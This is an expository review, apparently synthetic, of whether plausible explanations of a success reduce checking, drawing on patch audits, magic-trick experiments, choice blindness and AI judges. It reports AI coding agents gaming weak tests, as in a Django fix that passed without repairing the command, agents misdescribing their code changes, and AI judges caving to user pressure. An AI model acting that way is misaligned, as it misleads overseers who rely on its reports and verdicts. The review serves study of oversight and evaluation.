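# Do plausible explanations of a success make evaluators stop checking?

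## What success should and should not tell an evaluator

Auditors, journal referees, managers and programmers who review each other's code usually see how a piece of work turned out and the reasons, or rationale, its maker gives for it. The outcome is often plain, but checking the rationale takes effort, such as rerunning an experiment, opening the cited sources or looking for errors line by line. People have long suspected that evaluators skip this effort when the work has succeeded and the rationale sounds right. Psychologists have studied parts of the problem since the 1970s. It is now a practical problem in AI, where systems give fluent explanations with their answers and a person or another AI system has to decide whether to accept them.

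Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes one such delivery. The task was to fix a bug in a C++ library for JSON, a text format for data. Inserting a list of values into an array could leave the array wrong. A language model wrote a note diagnosing the bug, and a coding agent (a language model that can edit and run code) then produced a fix that passed in all 32 situations Gao tried. The note attributed the bug to the iterator, the position marker that the insertion returns. But when Gao tested the broken version, the iterator was right in all 32 situations, while the array was right in only 20. So the fix worked, but the explanation was false, and the passing tests did not reveal this.

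In another of Gao's cases, the fix itself was bad. Django, a framework for building websites, had a "flush" command that failed to send waiting output immediately. The agent left the command broken and made every write flush instead. The official test writes some text, runs the flush command, writes again, and checks only whether a flush happened at some point. The writes had triggered one, so the test passed. When Gao cleared the record of flushes just before the command ran, he found that the command did nothing.

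### Three claims and how to measure them

The suspicion that plausible explanations of a success make evaluators stop checking combines three separate claims: that success makes an explanation more credible, that an explanation reduces checking, and that success and explanation together reduce checking more than either does alone.

To test whether success raises credibility, an experimenter shows everyone the same decision with the same facts and odds, changes only the outcome, and asks how good the decision was. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes this design and separates outcome bias, in which people think better of a decision because it turned out well, from hindsight bias, in which they see the known result as likelier than they did beforehand. The first shows up in ratings of the decision's quality and the second in estimates of probability. Participants in *Twin-2K-500*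 (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people, showed outcome bias, rating a physician's choice to operate 1.66 on a scale from −3 to 3 when the operation succeeded and 0.88 when the patient died.

Ratings cannot show whether an explanation reduces checking, because a reader who accepts an explained answer may have checked it thoroughly and found no errors. The experimenter has to keep the answer the same, vary only the explanation, and either record effort (minutes spent, sources opened, tests rerun) or plant a known error and count how many evaluators find it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of audit to AI overseers, models whose verdict decides whether another model's work is accepted. The audits kept the recommendation and the evidence fixed and varied the attached account of the work, from none to a step-by-step walkthrough. Half the recommendations contained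 a planted error.

Experimenters need four groups to measure the combined effect: success and failure, each with and without an explanation. Suppose evaluators check 80% of unexplained failures and 70% of explained ones, but 60% of unexplained successes and only 30% of explained ones. The explanation reduces checking by 10 percentage points after failure and 30 after success, and the 20-point difference is the interaction. A study of successes alone cannot measure it. The interaction also depends on whether the reduction is measured in percentage points or as a proportion. If an explanation cuts checking from 80% to 40% after failure and from 40% to 20% after success, it halves checking in both cases, but the drop in points is larger after failure. Experimenters have to choose the scale before they see the data.

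### How far success should move an evaluator

Some of the extra credence that success brings is deserved. Suppose an evaluator gives even odds that a rationale is sound. Work with a sound rationale succeeds 90% of the time, and work with an unsound one still succeeds 60% of the time. Bayes' rule, which fixes how a probability should change on new evidence, then gives:

P(sound | success) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

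P(sound | failure) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2

A failure is much more informative than a success here. A success multiplies the odds of soundness by 1.5 (0.9 over 0.6), while a failure divides them by four. An evaluator who wanted to be 95% sure from successes alone would need eight independent ones in a row, and passing the same test eight times on the same code would count as only one.

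So an evaluator who thinks better of a rationale after a success is biased only if their opinion changes by more than the two success rates justify. In the surgery question, the rates justify almost no change, because the participants already knew the operation's death rate and could learn little about the physician's reasoning from one patient's death. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out more generally that outcomes depend on how uncertainty resolves, so they can stand in for the quality of decisions only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decision maker has the right incentives and enough information to learn the true probabilities.

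Software repair gives some idea of real rates, because researchers can audit patches (changes to code) that already passed. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, and reran 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of them. In one task the original test tried only a text password, so 25 patches that mishandle other kinds of input passed. For that flaw, the success rate of unsound work was 100%, so a pass was no evidence that a patch was free of it. Audits by hand found roughly similar rates. *EviACT* (2026) reports that of 100 sampled patches, 78 were correct, 12 merely fitted the tests and 10 could not be decided by the auditors. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) reports 43 of 50 correct for one agent and 45 of 50 for another, though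 a single author judged the patches and knew which method had produced each one.

A stricter standard gives a lower figure. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked the maintainers of three software projects whether they would accept patches that had passed the tests, and estimated that they would reject roughly half, some for style. The maintainers also reviewed failed patches on 27 issues and found that valid work had failed the tests on only one. This fits the arithmetic above, in which failure is more informative than success. Failure still doesn't prove that a fix is bad. OpenAI points out that tests can be too strict because their writers meant to validate one specific change, not every acceptable one.

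These audits give the chance that a patch is right once it has passed, but not the rate at which unsound work succeeds, which is the 0.6 in the example. For that, an evaluator needs to know how often a test passes wrong patches as well as how often it passes right ones. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures both. When agents write the tests themselves, wrong patches can pass very often. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), the benchmark's designers replaced the whole body of a mail-handling function with a line that returns zero, and the function still met all three conditions of a test written by GPT-5.4.

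The audits also cover the fix, not the reasoning behind it. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the reasoning by scoring how agents worked. It classes 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs as "Lucky Passes", successes that came from blind retries, missing verification or similarly disordered work. The share ranges from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model.

### When a check is worth its cost

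A belief that the rationale is probably sound does not settle whether to check it. A simple stopping rule does: check when

(chance of a flaw) × (chance that the check catches it) × (cost of missing it) > (cost of the check)

Suppose a missed flaw adds ten hours of work later, and a check takes an hour and a half and finds an existing flaw half the time. After a failure, the chance of a flaw is 0.8, so a check saves 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4 hours of later work on average. After a success, the chance is 0.4, so a check saves 2 hours. An evaluator with time for only one check should check the failure. An evaluator with time for both should also check the success, because the 2 hours saved are more than the hour and a half spent. If a check took three hours, only the failure would be worth checking.

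This ordering assumes that a missed flaw does equal harm in both cases, which is often false. Nobody ships a patch that fails its tests, so a hidden flaw in its rationale may waste only four hours of further work. Checking after the failure then saves 0.8 × 0.5 × 4 = 1.6 hours, less than the 2 hours saved by checking the successful patch, which is headed for release. The chance of catching the flaw also varies. In the Django case, rerunning the official test would never have exposed the broken command.

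The rule ignores the harm done when a check leads an evaluator to reject sound work. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a framework for testing how well people work with AI, accounts for this harm by basing the threshold for objecting on how common errors are and how harmful false alarms and misses are.

Suppose the evaluator now reads the rationale and finds sound rationales convincing twice as often as unsound ones, whatever the outcome. The other numbers stay the same.

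| Outcome | Rationale | Chance of a flaw | Hours a check saves | Worth 1.5 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | not read | 0.80 | 4.0 | yes |
| Failure | read, convincing | 0.67 | 3.3 | yes |
| Success | not read | 0.40 | 2.0 | yes |
| Success | read, convincing | 0.25 | 1.25 | no |

An unbiased evaluator checks three of the four cases and skips only the success with a convincing explanation. An experiment that found this pattern would have found an interaction between success and explanation. To show that evaluators were making a mistake, it would also have to show that they skipped checks that would have been worth the effort.

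The result in that last row depends entirely on the factor of two. If a language model can write an equally convincing rationale for sound and unsound work, the factor is one, the chance of a flaw stays at 0.40, and the evaluator should still check the success, however well the rationale reads. An explanation can also make checking easier. The note on the JSON bug gave a specific cause that Gao could test. Under the stopping rule, such an explanation is a reason to check more.

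Some evidence suggests that written accounts are informative in practice. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared agents' descriptions of their changes with the code in 23,247 pull requests. They flagged 1.7% as badly mismatched, and project maintainers accepted 28.3% of those, compared with 80.0% of the rest. Most often, the description claimed changes that the code did not contain. Maintainers may have accepted fewer of the flagged pull requests because they noticed the mismatches, or because the work was unfinished. More than half of the flagged pull requests came from one agent, and some of the descriptions were placeholders.

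### Plausible and faithful explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausible explanations of a language model's answer, which convince the reader, from faithful ones, which report what produced the answer. It warns that when an explanation's faithfulness has legal consequences, one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case.

Readers can rate plausibility directly, but faithfulness is harder to assess because nobody can look up a model's reasons. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, defines faithfulness by the gap between the concepts that an explanation implies were influential and those that actually were. To estimate the gap, Matton has a second model rewrite the question with one concept altered, then measures how far the answer shifts. If the answer depends on something the explanation never mentions, the explanation is unfaithful.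 Other researchers use other proxies, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary by task and model.

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) observes that a reasoning trace, the text a model produces while working towards its answer, may be faithful to the model's own computation and still be wrong about what it is meant to explain. The JSON note may be an example. The agent may have acted on the belief that the iterator was at fault, but that belief was false, which Gao discovered by testing the library rather than the agent.

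### Accepting more and judging worse

An evaluator who accepts more answers after reading explanations has not necessarily become a worse judge. Signal detection theory keeps the two apart. Discriminability, written d′, is how well a judge tells correct answers from incorrect ones. The decision criterion, c, is how much it takes for the judge to accept. Let H be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and F the share of incorrect ones. Then, in the form that Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, use for AI judges (models that grade other models' output):

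d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means the evaluator accepts everything more readily, whether it is right or wrong.

The tests in the Bayes example can be treated as a judge with H = 0.9 and F = 0.6. Their d′ is 1.03 and their c is −0.77, which is lenient. If c were about zero and d′ stayed the same, they would pass 70% of sound work and 31% of unsound work. Success would then raise the probability of soundness from 0.5 to 0.70, and failure would lower it to 0.30. Failure was so much more informative than success in the original example because the tests were lenient.

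Whether stricter or more lenient tests are right more often depends on how much of the work is sound. When half of it is sound, the stricter tests are right 70% of the time and the lenient ones 65%. When four-fifths of it is sound, the stricter tests are still right 70% of the time, but the lenient ones are right 80% of the time.

Chen and colleagues count a rejected error as a hit, so a lower c means that evaluators reject more readily, and its sign has to be flipped before comparing it with other published figures. Small samples often produce rates of 0 or 1, where z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the usual remedy, which is to add half a case to the count and one to the total, so that ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11.

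The distinction matters because overall accuracy can hide a shift in c. In Cai and colleagues' study, explanations made AI judges more willing to accept without clearly changing their average d′. In Chen and colleagues' audits, detailed traces made some overseers more willing to reject. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) attributes poor results among human advice-takers to both quantities, because people were not good enough at telling good AI advice from bad and also relied on it too little. Neither d′ nor c measures checking, since a judge who trusts a reliable supplier without opening any sources may accept exactly what a careful judge would until the supplier makes a mistake.

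## Magic tricks: false solutions and swapped choices

Magic tricks are useful to psychologists who study how people explain a success. Spectators see that a trick worked but not how, and most of them rule out the supernatural and look for a method. The experimenter knows the true method, so can tell whether each spectator's explanation is right. The experimenter can also change a single gesture to suggest a different cause for the same result.

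In *The Magic Way* (1988), the magician Juan Tamariz wrote about the false solution, a wrong explanation of how a trick works that the magician leads spectators to consider. *Too perfect to be good?* (Pailhès, Lee and Kuhn, 2022) gives an example in which a magician pretends, a little clumsily, to hide a card in his palm while really using duplicates. Spectators suspect that he palmed the card, and he can later show them that they are wrong. Magicians expect spectators who have considered a false solution to miss the true method even after the false one has been ruled out.

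### Six identical cards

In *Magicians fix your mind*, Thomas and Didierjean (2016) tested the idea with a simple prediction trick. A participant picked one of six face-down cards, and the magician revealed that he had predicted it. The trick worked because all six cards were identical. Before the trick, some participants heard the claim that the magician could influence their choice with his gestures. This explanation is far-fetched, but participants who heard it were less likely to work out the real method than those who only watched the trick.

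The experimenters also asked participants to suppose that their answer was wrong and to look for another. *Magic and cognition* (De Lucas and Duñabeitia, 2026), a review of 55 studies that used magic, reports that 80% still failed to find the real method and assumed that the trick had no simpler solution. The review describes the first explanation as already ruled out by then. But the original researchers' follow-up, *It is magic! How impossible solutions prevent the discovery of obvious ones?* (Thomas, Didierjean and Kuhn, 2018), describes the question as only hypothetical and reports that most participants found the real method once the experimenters had explicitly ruled the gestures out. If so, the false explanation kept participants from finding the real method only while they could still believe it.

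Psychologists call this kind of blocking the Einstellung effect. In 1942 Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jars, all solvable by the same method. They kept using it even on a puzzle that had a quicker solution. Many then failed a puzzle that the method could not solve, because they spent their two and a half minutes retrying the method.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet later found the effect in chess masters, as Thomas and colleagues recount. Asked for the shortest checkmate, most masters found a familiar five-move solution and missed a shorter one, which they could find when the familiar one was unavailable. They said they were looking for alternatives, but eye tracking showed that they kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered to the familiar solution. An experimenter who recorded only time spent would have concluded that the masters were checking thoroughly.

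### A palmed card that was never palmed

The 2016 result contradicted the magicians, because the false solution stopped influencing people once the experimenters had ruled it out. Thomas and colleagues suspected that the claim about gestures was too weak a test. Magicians usually suggest something much more obvious, through their actions rather than in words.

For the follow-up, 120 students at Goldsmiths, University of London, each watched one of three live versions of a card trick, with 40 per version. The magician showed that the cards in his deck were all different, placed the queen of clubs on top and said he would send it to his back pocket. A duplicate queen was already there. He turned the first queen face down on the deck, reached into his pocket with his left hand and brought out the duplicate.

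The versions differed in what he did with that hand on the way. In one, he closed it in an exaggerated imitation of palming the queen and reached straight into his pocket. In another, he made the same gesture, then froze and opened the hand to show it was empty. In the third, he showed the empty hand without the palming gesture. Afterwards the spectators had unlimited time to say what the secret was.

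| What the magician's left hand did | Named the duplicate | Named palming | Named no specific method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No palming gesture, shown empty | 87.5% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Palming gesture, then shown empty | 60% | 2.5% | 37.5% |
| Palming gesture, never shown empty | 12.5% | 82.5% | 5% |

Both the suggestion of palming and the lack of evidence against it contributed to the drop from 87.5% to 12.5%. The spectators who did best had seen no palming gesture and had also seen an empty hand, which ruled out palming. Those who did worst had seen a hand close as if around a card, and then a card come out of a pocket. Palming fitted everything they saw, so it was a reasonable guess. No version of the experiment left out both the gesture and the empty hand, so the results don't show how much each cause contributed.

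The drop from 87.5% to 60% is better evidence of a bias. Both groups saw that the hand was empty, and the researchers made the two versions nearly identical in length and movements. Ruling out palming should have made a duplicate card seem more likely, whether or not the spectator had first suspected palming. Yet 35 of 40 spectators found the duplicate without the gesture and only 24 of 40 with it. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 46 percentage points.

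Spectators who did find the duplicate were about equally sure of it in both versions, with an average confidence of 5.29 without the gesture and 4.92 with it on a scale from 1 to 7. The difference was not statistically significant, but the groups were too small to exclude a real difference of about one point. Thomas and colleagues suggest that solving the trick may bring a sudden feeling of certainty that clears away the old idea. *Working wonders?* gives some support for a link between insight and confidence. When 50 people tried to explain 34 tricks, they were more confident in the solutions that came to them in a flash of insight, and those solutions were more often correct.

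### Why a refuted idea might still limit the search

Only one of the 40 spectators who saw the palming gesture refuted still gave palming as the explanation. Most of those who dropped palming but could not find the right explanation said that they did not know, or mentioned misdirection without saying how it worked.

To explain this, Thomas and colleagues propose that a false solution also leads people to adopt broader assumptions about the problem. The palming gesture suggests that there is one queen of clubs and that it travels from the deck to the pocket in the magician's hand. The empty hand disproves only that the queen travels in the hand. Spectators can still assume that a single queen travels to the pocket and look for another way to hide it. They cannot find the answer while they assume this, because the queen on the deck never moves. The researchers call the remaining assumptions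 a "peripheral representation" and argue that searching within them takes less effort than questioning them.

The pattern of answers fits this account but does not confirm it, because the experimenters never asked spectators whether they still believed there was only one queen. If the account is right, a hint against that belief should help more than further proof that the hand was empty. A later experiment could test this.

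The disagreement with the 2016 study has several possible causes. Thomas and colleagues think it matters that spectators worked out the palming explanation for themselves, which takes deeper processing than hearing a claim about gestures. Kuhn similarly says in *Magic trick study*, Goldsmiths' announcement of the results, that people seem to get stuck on a solution once they have made the effort to construct it. The researchers also suggest that participants gave up the gesture explanation easily because they had accepted it only as better than nothing. But the two experiments used different tricks as well as different kinds of suggestion. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to use the same trick throughout, stating the false solution to some spectators and only implying it to others.

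The answer matters for evaluators because a written rationale states the cause directly, as the claim about gestures did. If the effort of working out an explanation makes it hard to give up, evaluators should give up a refuted rationale more easily when someone else wrote it than they would a theory of their own. But they would still have to refute it first, and neither experiment asked participants to do that.

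### Failing to find a method and deciding to stop

Neither experiment measured checking directly. The researchers asked for a method and counted correct answers, so a wrong answer could come from someone who stopped early or from someone who thought hard without finding the method. The spectators who saw palming refuted and then named no method seem closer to the second group. They knew they had no answer, so they cannot have stopped because an explanation satisfied them.

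Complacency is more plausible among the 33 spectators who named palming when the hand stayed closed. They may have stopped because the explanation seemed good enough, or they may have considered other methods and decided palming was the most likely. The experimenters asked the other two groups for confidence ratings but not this one, so the study does not show whether these spectators felt they understood the trick. The 2016 follow-up question comes closer to measuring a decision to stop, because participants who assumed no simpler method existed had little reason to keep looking.

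A direct test of checking would have been easy to add, because the first queen was still on top of the deck and any spectator who turned it over would have discovered the duplicate. An experimenter could offer spectators the chance to inspect one thing, perhaps at a small cost, and count how many accept with and without the palming gesture.

The trick also worked every time, so the experiments can show whether having one explanation makes it harder to find another, but not whether success adds to this effect. Testing that would require some trials in which the magician pulled the wrong card from his pocket.

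### A trick that nearly works

Pailhès and colleagues did vary how successful a trick was, to test the Too Perfect theory, which the magician Rick Johnsson proposed in 1970. It holds that a flawless trick can leave spectators with no explanation except the correct one, which spoils the trick. A small mistake might make the audience think the magician is really attempting something difficult, such as reading a mind. Magicians disagree about the theory. John Carney would rather call it the "What-Else?" theory, because he thinks the problem is the lack of another explanation.

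In the first experiment, 123 people watched a video in which a woman thought of the nine of diamonds and the magician named either that card or the six of diamonds. Viewers were more impressed by the exact hit and enjoyed it more, which goes against the theory. The second experiment, with 338 people, added a version in which the magician explained his near miss by saying he had seen the nine upside down in her mind. The researchers also asked viewers how the trick worked.

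The woman in the video was the magician's accomplice. More viewers correctly suspected this after the exact hit than after the near misses, as the theory predicts. After the near miss without an excuse, more viewers attributed the performance to luck.

This result is consistent with ordinary reasoning from evidence, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if success made people stop questioning. An accomplice makes an exact hit almost certain, whereas a lucky guess rarely produces one, so a hit should raise the probability of an accomplice. Here, success made an unflattering explanation more credible.

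The finding rests on few people, since only about 24 of the 265 explanations that the researchers analysed (9.1%) counted as correct, and these included answers that attributed the trick to video editing. Viewers of a magic trick also expect someone to deceive them, whereas a manager reading a colleague's report usually doesn't and might take the same success as a reason to relax.

The second experiment had three of the four groups needed to measure how success and explanation combine: a success without an added explanation, a near miss without one, and a near miss with one. It lacked a success with an added explanation, the group most relevant to whether plausible explanations make evaluators stop checking. Pailhès and colleagues propose testing something similar in future work. The magician would name the right card every time, but in some versions he would first appear to study the spectator's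 facial expressions. They predict that this would make viewers less likely to suspect the real method.

They cite an earlier experiment by other researchers, which suggests that such a story would work better on some people than on others. When people explained mind-reading tricks, analytical thinkers more often proposed physical methods, while intuitive thinkers more often gave explanations that matched the magician's story.

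### Magicians' explanations of their own success

Magicians also have to explain why their tricks work, and can draw on years of successful performances. Kuhn, Pailhes and Cole (2025), in *Expertise in magicians*, surveyed 197 magicians with an average of 26.5 years' experience. They asked how impressed an audience would be if a magician discovered the number a spectator was thinking of. The spectator could choose from 1 to 4, 1 to 10 and so on, up to any number. The magicians expected the audience to be much more impressed when a wider range made a lucky guess less likely. In an earlier experiment with real viewers, the range had made almost no difference.

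Kuhn and colleagues describe an earlier study that distinguishes knowing that a trick works from knowing why. The study looked at forces, which are techniques for steering a spectator towards a card while the choice seems free. Magicians predicted very well how often one force, which relies on the position of the card, would succeed. But when they rated what made the "criss-cross" force work, they put most weight on the delay between the deceptive move and the moment the spectator takes the card. In experiments, the delay had no effect.

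The survey suggests how a mistake like this could go uncorrected. Magicians judge their performances mainly by watching the audience's reactions and rarely use questionnaires. They can see from the reactions whether a trick fooled people, but a magician who always leaves a delay, and always succeeds, never sees what happens without one. This problem is different from losing interest in checking, because the magicians were getting plenty of feedback, but it could not reveal the error.

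It is also a reason not to accept the magicians' theory of false solutions on their authority alone. Experimental support for the theory is still thin. De Lucas and Duñabeitia found a median sample of 50 people in the 55 studies they reviewed, and called for preregistered designs and direct replications. Forty per cent of the studies came from the United Kingdom. The two false-solution experiments share two authors, and each used a single card trick. In another study in the review, researchers gave participants two implausible explanations of a trick and told them that both were wrong. This made participants more likely to get stuck, and later hints helped them get unstuck. The result fits the idea that false solutions can narrow a search, but the researchers were trying to get people stuck and did not measure whether they had stopped checking.

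### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Psychologists have also used a magic trick to study the reasons people give for their own decisions. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead.

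*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and lists replications with consumer products, moral decisions and symptom reports. In the other trials, participants explained a choice they had not made. This effect is known as choice blindness. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that some participants mentioned features that only the wrong face had. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, researchers found no significant difference between the reasons given for real and swapped choices on measures such as certainty, specificity and emotion.

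Participants who don't mention a swap may still have noticed it. The share of undetected swaps falls from 87% to 70% when what participants reported after the experiment is also counted. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, which measured people's pupils, reports signs that some of them register the swap without mentioning it. Those participants would still have given reasons for a choice they hadn't made, but out of politeness or doubt rather than because they missed the swap.

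Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, applied the method to people who rate AI answers. Developers use these ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses. Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs to compare. Four times per person, the page where raters justified their choice showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as the one they had selected. The page did not show the other response or the letter of the response they had actually picked.

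Raters objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 raters missed all four of theirs. The raters' justifications for swapped responses were as long as those for responses they had chosen, and took about as much time to write. In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The rater had chosen a response about the planet Venus and its association with the devil. The page then displayed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

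The 91% probably overstates how many swaps went unnoticed. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the rater wrote, in a box meant for reasons, that the displayed response was not the one they had selected. A complaint about its quality did not count. Nine raters who had not objected to any swap described the swapping in a questionnaire at the end. Some justifications matched the response the rater had originally chosen, so those raters may have been giving their real reasons for that choice.

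Many of the choices may also have reflected weak preferences. The raters agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56.1% of the time, not far above chance. Someone who barely prefers one response can find something good to say about either. The instruction to justify a response may also have led raters to judge the text they were shown afresh. Their comments could then be sincere opinions of that text but no evidence of why they had chosen the other response.

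Even so, the result weakens the common safeguard of asking raters to write down their reasons, which is supposed to show that they compared the responses carefully. Wu's raters gave normal-looking reasons for the response they had rejected, so a fluent justification is poor evidence of a careful comparison. In the terms used for AI explanations, these justifications were plausible but often unfaithful.

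Raters made each choice before the swap, so the recorded choice could be sound even if the reason attached to it was not. The experiment therefore does not show that 91% of such ratings are wrong. Wu argues that raters who notice a swap but say nothing corrupt the training data as much as those who never notice, but this holds only if the swap changes the recorded choice.

Wu simulated that possibility separately by reversing some of the labels used to train reward models, which learn to predict people's choices and then score new answers. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed in the smaller of two models, and about 33% in the larger. The usual test, which counts how often the preferred response gets the higher score, did little to reveal the reversals. In the smaller model, reversing 10% of the labels lowered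 that figure by only 0.9 percentage points.

When Wu reversed half the labels, picking the highest-scoring of 64 answers was no better than picking one at random. The scores of the selected answers still rose with the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

### AI judges told that they chose the other answer

An obvious remedy is to replace human raters with AI judges. Wu tested fifteen models as judges, all from 2024 or 2025, on 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose a response and explained why. The experimenter then calmly thanked it for preferring the other response and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the swapped choice at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

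In a pilot, the model DeepSeek-V3 first described one response as "unhelpful and repetitive". When it was told that it had preferred that response, it described the same text as focused, clear and relevant. As with the human raters, the new reasons read well but contradicted the original choice.

The low acceptance rates do not show that the models had better access to their reasons than people did. Both responses and the model's own first answer were still in the conversation, while the human raters saw only one response and had to remember the other. When Wu had the models state a choice without any reasoning, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected the claim almost every time, and one accepted it less often.

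Wu concludes that some models were only matching the claim against their earlier text. Checking a written record is still a good way for an overseer to catch a false claim, and the written reasons made this easier in those four models. The human raters had no such record because they wrote their reasons after the swap.

The record did not help when the experimenter openly disagreed. The experimenter correctly stated the model's choice but said that the other response was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median reversal rate across thirteen models was 91.4%. Because the experimenter gave no argument, these reversals show deference to the person asking rather than persuasion by a plausible explanation.

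## What makes an explanation feel sufficient

The magic experiments did not show whether spectators who settled on a false solution stopped looking because it satisfied them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen proposes in *The seductions of clarity* (2021) that people often stop looking when an explanation feels clear.

### Clarity as a signal to stop

Nguyen starts from the fact that people don't have the time or attention to fully investigate every question that matters to them. They need a quick way to tell when they have probably thought enough. In a later lecture, *Hostile Epistemology*, he lists some things he failed to look into that week, including whether his university's updated spreadsheet was still calculating grades correctly.

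Nguyen suggests that people ration their effort by treating confusion as a sign that they should keep investigating and clarity, the feeling associated with understanding, as a sign that they can stop. Clarity can occur without understanding, and Nguyen argues that this must be possible for the signal to be useful, because a signal that came only after a complete investigation would save no effort. But it follows that anyone who can produce the feeling artificially can get people to stop before they find the flaws.

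Nguyen works out how someone might do this by asking what real understanding is like. A person who understands a subject can see how its parts connect, sort new cases quickly, and produce explanations and pass them on. A manipulator needs a set of ideas that makes all this feel easy. He has two advantages over an honest teacher: the ideas only have to seem clear while people are examining them, and they don't have to be true, so he can simplify them as much as he likes.

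Nguyen's first example is conspiracy theories, which can explain almost any event, including the objections of outsiders, by the same hidden plot. His second example, which involves no manipulator, comes from a university where he once worked. Students' scores on multiple-choice tests of critical thinking counted as evidence that a class was meeting its goals, which counted as evidence for the department and then for the whole university. Each step was easy to follow and report. Nguyen worries that this ease keeps people from asking whether the scores are a good measure of education at all.

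He calls his account a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. Some of his evidence concerns fluency, the ease with which people process information. In experiments, people more readily believed statements that were familiar or printed in a legible font. This shows that ease affects belief, but someone can believe a statement and still check it.

The hypothesis is also harder to test than it seems. Nguyen says in a footnote that clarity need not close a question for good, and may only make it a lower priority. If so, people with plenty of time and no other questions to consider might check a clear explanation as carefully as a confusing one. The effect would appear only when people had to divide their attention among several questions, so an experiment that gave each person one explanation and unlimited time could miss it.

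### Trout's case against the feeling

The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the sense of understanding is a poor guide to truth, because biases can easily produce it. As Nguyen recounts, Trout thinks scientists should largely ignore the feeling and judge an explanation by whether the model behind it makes good predictions. Nguyen accepts that this may be right for science, where a community can work on a question for generations. But he doesn't think Trout's advice helps someone who has to decide today which questions to leave alone.

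Trout's advice needs some care when the work has already succeeded. A reader of the false JSON diagnosis could easily have taken the passing tests as a successful prediction, but only a test of the iterator itself exposed the mistake.

Nguyen expects false clarity to be most dangerous in subjects such as morality, where mistakes have no obvious results, and less dangerous in bridge building, where people learn that their theory is wrong when bridges fall down. But a bridge can stay up for reasons its builder has misunderstood, and looking at it won't reveal the mistake.

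As a defence, Nguyen recommends learning to distrust ideas that feel too clear, much as people have learned to distrust food that is too sweet. In signal detection terms, this raises the criterion for accepting clear explanations. It helps evaluators tell true explanations from false ones only if the false ones feel too clear more often. Otherwise, evaluators will reject more good explanations along with the bad ones.

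### How well people understand a zipper

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) tested how far people's feeling of understanding can exceed their actual understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. The researchers first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items work, such as a can opener and a zipper. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step account of how the parts make the item work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

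Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of how devices work lower after writing explanations than before, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

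The reason the ratings fall is less certain. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can be a request for instructions. People who can operate a zipper may rate their understanding highly because they have answered that easier question. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that trying to explain one thing also exposes the illusion of understanding unrelated things. So people can become less confident about zippers without finding a particular missing step in their account of how one works. Failing at any explanation may make them more modest in general.

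Participants in these experiments discovered their ignorance by trying to produce an explanation. An evaluator who reads someone else's explanation doesn't have to do this, and may never notice which steps they couldn't have supplied. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that people who watch an explanation are especially likely to overrate their understanding. It cites Rozenblit and Keil for this, but their participants gave the inflated ratings before anyone had explained the items to them. Their experiment shows that people can feel they understand something without an explanation, but it doesn't show how much a polished explanation adds to that feeling.

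### Irrelevant neuroscience

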